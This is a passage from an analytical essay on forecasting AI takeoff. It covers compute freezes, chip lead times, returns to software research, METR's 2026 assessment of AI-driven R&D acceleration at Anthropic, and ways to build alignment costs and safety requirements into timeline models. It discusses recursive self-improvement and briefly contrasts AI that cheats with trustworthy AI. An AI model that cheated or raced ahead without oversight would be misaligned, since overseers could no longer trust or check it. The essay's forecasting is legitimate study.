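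If an SAR is due in 2027, as in the November forecast, a freeze at the start of that year would resemble the later stop more than the earlier one. It would probably delay the SAR by about a year, perhaps somewhat more because compute is growing faster now than the model projected for 2029. Most of the added time would come after the SAR. In the run with the 2029 stop, the AC arrived only one year later, but the takeoff took 2.7 years longer.

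A company could partly offset a freeze by moving chips from serving customers to research experiments. The *Compute Forecast* behind the AI 2027 scenario projected that the leading company would come to use about 35% of its compute for experiments and about 20% for serving customers. Moving all of the customer-serving compute to experiments would increase experiment compute by a factor of about 1.6. That equals only five months of growth at a factor of three a year, and the company would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

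### A model in which compute is the only input

In the AI Futures Model, labour can keep research going when compute stops growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the stricter assumption that experiment compute is the only input to software progress. It forecasts METR's time horizon as a function of effective compute.

Their equation for software has the same form as the one in the AI Futures Model, except that experiment compute raised to a power *λ* takes the place of research effort. When compute grows steadily, software efficiency settles into growing *λ/β* times as fast as experiment compute. If training and experiment compute both grow at rate *g*, then:

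*growth rate of the time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g*

Here *γ* is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The 1 in the brackets represents larger training runs, and *λ/β* represents better software. Everything on the right except *g* is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The argument holds only if *γ* stays the same as AI becomes more capable. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size and training compute but share nearly the same training methods. If *γ* is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for each family. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after adjusting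 for some models' inefficient use of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues don't treat this test as decisive, however. It covered only two families, and the line flattened somewhat among the largest models.

They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, in which growth stays close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI that can complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate would then arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth has slowed. By the same logic, a slowdown that begins before AGI should delay ASI by more than it delays AGI.

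Adding human researchers to the equation makes little difference. Halving compute growth then reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, if staff numbers keep growing at their recent rate. By the same calculation, stopping compute growth completely would remove about 90% of the growth in the time horizon. The slowdown is smaller in the AI Futures run, where a quarter of the original speed remains.

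The forecast dates are based on the trend from 2019 to 2025, when the time horizon doubled every seven months. By April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. Unless compute growth sped up in the same proportion, the time horizon has been growing faster than it would if its growth were strictly proportional to compute growth. AI assistance with research is one possible explanation, and the model excludes it by design. The delays it predicts are therefore best read as estimates of what would happen if AI labour could not make up for missing compute, and the next section examines whether it could.

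### How the length of takeoff responds

The illustrative formula for takeoff, *T = D / (c + m × s)*, shows how much each of the two routes contributes. With the baseline values, *c* = *s* = 0.5, *m* = 5 and *D* = 4, takeoff lasts 1.33 years. If training compute stops growing and nothing else changes, *c* falls to zero and *T* rises to only 1.6 years. If the lack of new experiment compute also halves *s*, the result is:

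*T = 4 / (0 + 5 × 0.25) = 3.2 years*

Most of the delay therefore comes through experiments. The next table extends the calculation to less extreme cases, assuming roughly that the change in *s* is proportional to the change in compute growth.

| Growth in compute | *c* | *s* | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the baseline rate | 1.0 | 0.75 | 10 months |
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 months |
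| Half the baseline rate | 0.25 | 0.375 | 23 months |
| None | 0 | 0.25 | 38 months |

Doubling the growth rate of compute brings the forecast date forward by six months, while stopping growth delays it by 22 months. Baseline progress is already so fast that accelerating it further saves little time.

The stop makes takeoff 2.4 times as long in this formula, compared with three times or more in the AI Futures runs. The comparison is loose because the runs measure takeoff from the AC and the formula measures it from AGI. The formula also assumes that AI keeps multiplying software progress by five with no additional chips. If a shortage of compute for experiments reduced that multiplier to four, takeoff would last 4 years instead of 3.2. If AI gave no help with research, *m* would be 1 and the stop would lengthen takeoff from 4 years to 16, the same fourfold slowdown as in the hand calculation,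 which also left out AI's contribution.

### How fast compute is likely to grow

The forecasts already include some slowing of compute growth. In the AI Futures baseline, growth in experiment compute falls from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 2 a year by 2030. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow, before allowing for the effect of AI on research. Anyone who adds a chip shortage to the model therefore needs to check how much of the resulting slowdown the baseline already includes.

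One reason to expect slower growth is that a leading company can't keep outgrowing the industry. AI 2027 forecasts that, each year through 2027, the world's supply of AI compute will grow by a factor of 2.25 and the leading company's share of it by a factor of 1.5, so the company's compute will grow by a factor of 3.4. If its share kept growing by that factor, a company that started with a fifth of the world's AI compute would own all of it after four years, and could then grow only as fast as the total.

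Longer construction times are another reason. Epoch AI argues that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the resulting AI. Small companies can rent chips within days, but the largest projects need new power stations and chip factories.

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Typical lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Close to none |
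| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a chip factory substantially upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times matter because investors don't know what a much larger AI will earn. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI instead expects investors to fund compute growth in steps, perhaps increasing compute tenfold and waiting to see what the resulting products earn before paying for the next increase, and each step takes longer as lead times grow.

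Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this stock was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate, the stock would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay that until about 2035. Spending would then grow at roughly half the old rate, measured in orders of magnitude a year. Compute growth would slow by less than that, since each dollar buys more computation every year. The slowdown would therefore fall between the baseline and the half-rate row in the takeoff table, adding at most seven months to takeoff.

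A slowdown in compute growth would probably affect experiments first. Epoch AI thought that companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training, which would leave a smaller share for research. Software progress could therefore begin to slow while training runs were still growing just as fast, and someone who watched only the size of the largest runs would miss it.

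Power and chip production both contribute to the longer lead times. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. A data centre campus in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, two years after construction began. Meta expected its Hyperion cluster of more than 1.5 gigawatts only in late 2029 or 2030. Equipment for upgrading a chip factory takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the factory then needs time to install it and bring production up to standard.

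Memory can be a separate constraint, because a very large AI runs efficiently only if it fits in the memory of a group of closely linked chips. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra system, due in 2027, links chips with a combined 150 terabytes of fast memory. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expected that companies would not have enough of these systems until late 2028 or 2029, because an earlier Nvidia system came out in 2024 but reached gigawatt scale only in 2026. Until then, he thought, companies would need Google's chips or some other alternative to serve models with tens of trillions of parameters. This is one commentator's estimate, but if he is right, a company could have plenty of chips and still lack the right kind for its next model.

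Predictions that compute growth was about to slow have failed before. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that a leading model from 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a well-known one from 2012, an average increase of 5.3 times a year. It concluded that such growth could not continue for long and might already be slowing, because of the cost of training, the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors. Epoch AI still thought a factor of five a year achievable in 2025. The constraints CSET listed were real, but companies spent enough to overcome them.

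Forecasts of compute have done better than forecasts of software. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson both came close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy, although neither allowed for longer training runs. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they assumed would be 30% a year but was about 200%. Compute growth is therefore probably not the largest source of error in a timeline model, unless the forecast extends into the 2030s and lead times have had years to accumulate.

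### Could AI speed up its own supply of chips?

Compute might instead grow faster than these trends suggest, because AI can help to pay for chips and to improve them. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing by a factor of about 4.1 annually. If that trend continued to the end of 2031, revenue would reach $100 trillion a year, close to the size of the world economy, so growth must eventually slow. But if revenue grows faster than the cost of new hardware, Epoch AI's argument is weaker, because investors have less need to wait for evidence when existing products are already earning the money.

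Epoch AI's GATE model includes this link between earnings and investment. It implies that the best policy would be to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result Epoch AI calls dubious. Part of the problem is that GATE's adjustment costs don't explicitly represent the years it takes to build a factory, regardless of spending.

AI could also design better chips, run factories more efficiently and speed up construction. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model accounts for better chips through its equation for hardware research. In the AI Futures Model, the user enters a forecast of compute growth, and AI progress in the simulation doesn't change it. Whitfill and colleagues also take the path of compute as given.

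The omission affects the model run that stops compute growth. In reality, AI might speed up an unrestricted takeoff by improving the supply of chips, but it could not do this under a freeze. The developer therefore thought the model's threefold lengthening of takeoff was probably a slight underestimate.

This feedback matters more in a longer takeoff. If a new chip system takes about two years to go from release to gigawatt scale, as Nesov's example suggests, a chip designed by an AGI would arrive too late to affect a 16-month takeoff. Almost all the compute for such a takeoff would come from orders companies placed before AGI. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* allows that automating hardware and the wider economy might make a substantial difference within a year. That is more plausible for construction and factory output than for new chip designs. xAI built its Colossus data centre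 in 122 days, when similar projects usually take one to two years, so at least some lead times can shrink a great deal.

The illustrative formula can include this kind of delayed feedback. Suppose AI doubles the growth rate of training compute, from 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude a year, starting two years after AGI. In the baseline, ASI has already arrived by then, so the length of takeoff doesn't change. If AI doesn't help with software research, the faster compute growth shortens takeoff from four years to three years and four months.

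## Can AI research keep accelerating without more compute?

A freeze on new chips after AGI would barely delay superintelligence if AI can keep speeding up its own research on the chips a company already has, but it could add years if the research needs more and more experiments. Which of these happens depends on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how far extra researchers can make up for missing chips.

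### Returns to software research

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. More efficient software lets those chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, so research labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, *S*. The percentage growth rate of *S* is then proportional to:

*S^λ / S^β = S^(λ − β)*

The exponent *λ* is usually below 1, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. As before, *β* measures how much harder improvements become to find. The returns to software research compare the two exponents:

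*r = λ / β*

This *r* is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates on fixed hardware if *r* is above 1, because research labour grows fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty, but each doubling takes longer than the last if *r* is below 1. The exponent *r* in the AI Futures Model's equation for experiments is unrelated.

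If *β* is 0.5 and *λ* is 0.6, *r* is 1.2. After software efficiency first doubles, twice as much labour produces 1.52 times as much research, but improvements are 1.41 times as hard to find, so the second doubling takes 7% less time than the first. If the first doubling takes one month, the first ten take seven and a half months and make software about a thousand times as efficient. The next ten take less than four months.

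With *λ* at 0.4, *r* is 0.8. Twice as much labour now produces only 1.32 times as much research, so each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. The first ten doublings take 14 months and the next ten take 28. Progress can still be fast for a long time. If software efficiency had doubled every three months before AI took over the research, progress would slow to that rate only after about 16 doublings, when software would be 65,000 times as efficient.

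The value of *r* also changes how much compute growth matters after AGI. The next table applies these cases to the illustrative takeoff, in which AGI and ASI are four orders of magnitude apart and AI at first makes software research five times as fast. Compute growth affects this takeoff only by allowing larger training runs.

| *r* | Takeoff if training compute keeps growing | Takeoff if it stops growing |
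|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 13 months |
| 1.0 | 16 months | 19 months |
| 0.8 | 22 months | 32 months |

The freeze causes a delay of one month when *r* is 1.2 and ten months when it is 0.8. The delays would be longer if a shortage of experiments also slowed the software research.

### A simulation with compute held constant

In August 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated this feedback loop for the research organisation Forethought. The simulation begins when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which immediately raises research labour 900-fold. Compute then stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to check whether it is safe or legal.

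The results depend mainly on three quantities, which Davidson and Houlden drew at random from wide ranges:

| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | About 10 |

Their *r* already accounts for the fixed supply of experiment compute, which makes extra labour less useful. This is also why a 900-fold increase in labour speeds up software progress only eightfold in the median case.

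Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of the initial speed-up partly on a survey of five AI researchers. The researchers' direct estimates of how much such an AI workforce would accelerate AI progress averaged 5 times, but their separate estimates for each source of the speed-up combined to 14 times. Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplies half of AI progress, so they convert these figures to software speed-ups of 10 and 28 times. Their own median estimate is 8 times, which is lower than both.

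The simulations covered many combinations of values and measured how much progress each run made in a short period. A "year of progress" is the amount made in a year at the recent pace, including gains from both compute and software.

| Amount of progress | Chance of it happening within one year | Chance of it happening within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
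| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Most of this result comes from the initial speed-up. Software alone has to supply the progress, so fitting three years of progress into one requires software research to average six times its old pace. Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up gives a 60% chance of a factor above six and a 17% chance of a factor above 20, the average needed to fit in ten years of progress. The full simulation gives almost the same probabilities. The feedback loop makes some runs faster and others slower, with little net effect.

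The simulation also assumes that *r* falls by the same amount each time software efficiency doubles, reaching zero when software can improve no further. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings. If efficiency can grow by ten orders of magnitude in total, progress therefore accelerates only until software is about 50 times as efficient as at the start, though it remains fast well beyond that point.

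Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They are least sure how far software is from its limits. They also extrapolate smooth trends without modelling how AI would find the improvements, so their results don't account for a new kind of AI or for progress with the present kind ending early. Holding compute constant makes their forecast conservative, since a real company would probably keep buying chips.

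### How well can researchers replace experiments?

Davidson and Houlden assume that labour and experiment compute have an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. This elasticity, written *σ*, is the percentage by which a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute.

Researchers can make up for a shortage of chips if *σ* is high, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on smaller models. With a low *σ*, they eventually have to run large experiments, however carefully they plan them.

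The next table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute stays fixed. It uses the CES form with equal weights on labour and compute.

| *σ* | Gain from 10 times the labour | Gain from 1,000 times the labour | Gain from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
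| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | No limit |

When *σ* is below 1, further labour eventually adds almost nothing. The AI Futures Model treats coding labour this way. Its median setting corresponds to a *σ* of about 0.87 and caps the gain from coding labour alone at a factor of 15.

A cap of 15 still allows a fast takeoff. If software research could sustain 15 times its normal pace, it would cover the four orders of magnitude in the illustrative formula in just over six months, without any growth in compute. With a cap of 2, this would take four years. Better research taste can also raise the cap. If taste doubled, the cap with unlimited coding labour would rise from 15 to 30 times the original research effort.

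Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. In the simplest version of the analysis, *σ* is 2.58, so labour and compute replace each other easily.

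But as models grow, the experiments needed to improve them may have to grow too. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second analysis that divides research compute by training compute to count how many experiments a company can run near the scale of the largest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and this time the estimate of *σ* was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

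Whether software progress could grow explosively on fixed hardware depends largely on which of these analyses is right. If *σ* is above 1, explosive growth requires only that *λ* exceed *β*, as in the earlier example. If *σ* is exactly 1, *λ* multiplied by labour's share of research effort must exceed *β*. If *σ* is below 1, explosive growth requires improvements to become easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

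The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research.

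Both estimates of *σ* also assume that skill at predicting a large experiment's results from a small one stays fixed. A company that can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of the size can do a thousand times as many on the same hardware. If AI got better at such predictions, fixed hardware would limit research less than either estimate implies.

### Is the feedback already strong enough?

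Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take a different approach. They argue that nobody knows the right equation for combining human researchers, AI and experiments, and that the immediate question can be answered without one. It is enough to know how much research effort rises when AI improves slightly. AI progress is self-sustaining, in their terms, if it can accelerate without any growth in compute or human labour. The condition is:

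*r × u × v > 1*

*u* is the proportional gain in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *v* is the number of points AI gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. Cunningham and colleagues use separate symbols for the underlying quantities, but their "return to research" is the same ratio as *r*.

The estimate of *r* comes from comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. Both have roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. The estimate of *v*, 6.5, comes from the historical relationship between compute and the index. With these values, the condition holds if *u* is greater than 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

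Recent gains appear to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies from around that time had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

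With *u* at 9%, the product of the three terms is about 0.56. A 10% improvement in algorithms would eventually lead to a further 5.6%, which would lead to another 3.2%, and so on, for a total of about 23%. The feedback more than doubles the original improvement, but it fades out without further input from people or new chips.

This conclusion is sensitive to *r*. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate from Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting all stages of development. If research effort still only tripled each year, *r* would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall from their 9% to about 7% per point. But research effort may also have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding's share of its research compute had increased 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues expect *u* to keep rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining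 acceleration in the near future.

Training compute could also limit progress, even if researchers can run all the experiments they need. Some algorithms help only at a large enough scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms make AI more capable only up to a limit set by training compute. Beyond that limit, AI needs more chips before better algorithms can help. They cite work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues showing that past algorithmic progress has mostly helped large models. One possible reason is that companies expected to have more chips every year and looked for algorithms that would use them, an incentive that a compute freeze would change.

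Progress may also be uneven. If a program uses chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double the program's speed, however quickly it finds the improvements. AI may run out of improvements that it can test with little compute while harder problems, such as designing a new kind of model, still depend on people. A few months of acceleration would then be weak evidence of the following year's pace.

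### How much AI helps researchers now

The 9% figure depends on uplift, which researchers have measured in several ways, with very different results.

METR's trial in early 2025 found that experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. A year later, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more, but its new trial gave only very weak evidence of how much, because lower pay had changed who took part and some developers were running several AI agents at once, which made their working time hard to measure. METR's *Featured Research* also lists a survey in which 349 technical workers estimated how much AI had changed the value of their work.

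Anthropic has reported larger figures. The Decoder describes a March 2026 staff survey and a count of the code developers produced in the second quarter of that year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a later figure, which METR gathered from interviews and informal polls at Anthropic.

| Evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR trial, early 2025 | Time developers took with AI | 19% longer, with an interval of 2% to 39% |
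| METR survey, early 2026 | Workers' estimates of the value of their work | Median of 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic survey, March 2026 | Staff estimates of output with Claude Mythos Preview | Median of 4 times |
| Anthropic records, second quarter of 2026 | Code produced per developer | 8 times as much as before coding agents |
| METR interviews and polls, autumn 2026 | Staff estimates of productivity with Anthropic's best internal model | About 12 times |

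Anthropic thinks the survey result is somewhat too high and that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR argued that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. People also find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI.

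Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated that an eightfold increase in code would imply that AI more than doubled a researcher's total effective output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. According to The Decoder, Anthropic believes Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025, which would lower the estimate.

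Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would not show how fast AI is improving. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do, where doing more of one task cannot easily make up for doing less of another. Better technology can let the same chips do more work on tasks AI already performs, or it can let AI take over tasks that still need people. If a person is twelve times as productive at coding but still needs a week to decide what to try next, the whole project speeds up much less than twelvefold. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which would reduce the speedup further.

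### What METR found at Anthropic

METR measured progress at Anthropic directly, as well as asking staff about their productivity. It published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

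Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

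The result depends on which models the comparison includes. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's older models might understate how capable they were, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or Anthropic might have prepared its recent models less for benchmarks than its competitors did theirs.

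METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, to AI, but calls that share substantially uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR's interviewees said that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting staff, though there are signs that it will soon contribute more on its own. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was accelerating the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

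METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If software and training compute each supplied half of earlier progress, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, software must now be improving 2.8 times as fast as before for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast. That is already more than half of the fivefold speed-up that the illustrative formula assumes after AGI.

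The doubling does not show that progress has become self-sustaining. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, feedback of strength *F*, the product *r × u × v*, eventually multiplies the growth rate of capabilities by *1/(1 − F)*. A factor of 1.9 requires an *F* of 0.47 and a factor of 2.8 requires 0.64, both well below the threshold of 1 at which progress would become self-sustaining. But these values assume that the feedback has had time to take full effect. If it has strengthened only in recent months, *F* could be higher than current progress suggests. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with another model, in which progress can be fast without being self-amplifying, and can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible.

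The acceleration may also cover fewer capabilities than benchmark scores suggest. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which are easier for AI to practise and for researchers to score. Cunningham and colleagues show that capabilities useful for improving algorithms could accelerate while broader ones, such as judgement in unfamiliar situations, do not. AI research could then speed up a great deal without bringing ASI proportionately closer.

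METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. Zvi takes this as a reason to expect faster acceleration. But METR is not confident in its present assessment, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

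METR's findings also describe a company whose training compute was still growing, though no faster than before, so they cannot show how quickly research would proceed if growth stopped. The compute that researchers use for experiments can also increase sharply while training compute grows steadily.

Karthik Tadepalli argues that such an increase explains much of what METR saw. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

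*software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45*

Tadepalli calculates that AI labour accounts for less than half of the acceleration if R&D compute grew in proportion to AI uplift. He adds that this conclusion does not depend on the exact formula. The result still depends on how much extra compute Anthropic's researchers received, and an incentive to provide that compute is weaker evidence than a record of the chips they used.

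Under the formula, AI would have to multiply research labour by 6.5 to make software progress 2.8 times as fast with no extra R&D compute. If R&D compute grew by the same factor as labour, multiplying each by 2.8 would be enough. In that case, the same increase in labour without the extra chips would have made software progress only 1.8 times as fast, and Anthropic's overall progress would have been 1.4 times its old rate instead of 1.9.

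## How can alignment be written into a timeline model?

Alignment can delay superintelligence or bring it forward, depending on where it enters a timeline model. Safety work uses chips and researchers that could otherwise improve capabilities. Developers may have to wait for enough evidence that a stronger system is safe, and people may decide to slow down if they find evidence that existing systems are misaligned. But a company gets more research done with an AI that follows instructions and doesn't cheat.

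The table gives a formula for each role. Two of them extend the illustrative formula for takeoff length, *T = D / (c + m × s)*.

| Role of alignment | Formula | Effect on the date of ASI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost: safety work takes resources from capability research | *T = D / [c + m × s × (1 − a)^0.4]*, where *a* is the share of experiment compute that goes to safety | Later |
| Requirement: developers wait until they meet a safety standard | *t*(ASI) = max[*t*(possible), *t*(safe)] | Later, or no change |
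| Aid to capability: trustworthy AI does more useful research | *T = D / (c + h × m × s)*, where *h* is the factor by which trustworthiness speeds up software progress | Earlier |
| Signal: evidence of misalignment prompts a slowdown | Expected delay = P(evidence) × P(slowdown, given evidence) × length of slowdown | Later |

Forecasters would have to add these effects to the AI Futures Model's dates by hand, as they already do for other omissions. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Lifland put his median forecast at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and doesn't represent shortages of training data. Using a formula for such adjustments would at least let others see the assumptions behind them.

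### The cost of safety work

Suppose a company moves half of its experiment compute from capability research to safety. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 2.5 times the research effort from ten times the experiment compute makes effort proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.4. With half the compute, the company keeps:

*0.5^0.4 ≈ 0.76*

of its research effort. Software progress slows by the same proportion, so takeoff lasts:

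*T = 4 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.5 × 0.76) ≈ 1.67 years*

The baseline is 1.33 years, so the delay is four months. The cost rises steeply only when safety takes most of the compute.

| Share of experiment compute given to safety | Research effort left | Length of takeoff | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 16.6 months | 0.6 months |
| 25% | 89% | 17.6 months | 1.6 months |
| 50% | 76% | 20 months | 4 months |
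| 75% | 57% | 25 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 40% | 32 months | 16 months |

These delays are short partly because the company keeps increasing its training compute at the old rate. They also depend on the exponent of 0.4, which may be too low. The ranges in METR's simplified model imply an exponent between 0.52 and 0.88. Halving the compute would then leave 54% to 70% of research effort and cause a delay of five to ten months.

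After AGI, AIs will do much of the research labour, and they run on chips, as experiments do. A company that gave half of its AI workers and half of its experiments to safety would halve both inputs to capability research. In METR's model, this leaves 50% to 57% of research effort and causes a delay of 9 to 11 months.

The same decision made several years before AGI would delay it only slightly. A company that falls behind in software still has the easier improvements ahead of it, so the gap eventually stops growing. If research effort was rising by a factor of 1.6 a year, permanently cutting it to 76% of what it would have been would leave software at most seven months behind. Training compute provides half of the growth in effective compute, so AGI would arrive at most three and a half months late. This calculation leaves out AI's own contribution to research, and including it would lengthen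 the delay somewhat.

These calculations should include only additional safety work, because the models' trends come from companies that already do some. If a company already gives safety 10% of its experiment compute, raising the share to half lengthens takeoff by 3.4 months, compared with four months if it starts from zero. Outsiders would find it hard to check the starting share. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how they divide their compute, but notes that companies still need to develop systems for classifying its use. Some work would also be hard to classify, such as research that makes AI both safer and better at following instructions.

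### Waiting for a safety requirement

A requirement affects the date differently, because ASI arrives when the slower of two processes finishes:

*t(ASI) = max[t(possible), t(safe)]*

Here *t*(possible) is the date when a developer could build ASI, and *t*(safe) is the date when it has the evidence to meet the safety standard. In the illustrative takeoff, ASI becomes possible 16 months after AGI. If the safety work starts at AGI and takes a year, it causes no delay. If it takes five years, ASI arrives five years after AGI, a delay of three years and eight months. This is eleven times the delay caused by giving half of the experiment compute to safety.

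A five-year requirement also means that, within limits, the chip supply doesn't affect when ASI arrives. Even if compute stopped growing at AGI, ASI would become possible after 38 months but would not arrive until month 60, the same date as with continued growth, provided that the safety work didn't need the additional chips.

Giving safety research more compute can make ASI arrive sooner when a safety requirement is in force. For illustration, suppose that meeting the requirement takes five years if a company gives safety research 10% of its experiment compute, and that extra compute affects safety research the same way it affects capability research.

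| Share given to safety | ASI possible after | Requirement met after | ASI arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 months | 60 months | 60 months |
| 50% | 20 months | 32 months | 32 months |
| 80% | 26 months | 26 months | 26 months |
| 90% | 32 months | 25 months | 32 months |

Raising safety's share from 10% to 50% slows capability research by about three months, but ASI still arrives more than two years sooner. Above roughly 80%, capability research takes longer than safety research, so further safety spending delays ASI. But if safety depends on a few difficult ideas that more experiments can't speed up, ASI takes close to five years however much the company spends.

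### Who enforces the requirement, and how strictly?

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives a framework that shows when the formula applies. He compares a developer's "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, with its "safety range", the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith names three factors that determine whether a developer succeeds:

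- Safety progress extends the range, for example through better control of an AI's motives or tighter limits on what it can do.
- Risk evaluation estimates where the frontier and the range lie, and where the next system would fall.
- Capability restraint holds development back when the next system would fall outside the range.

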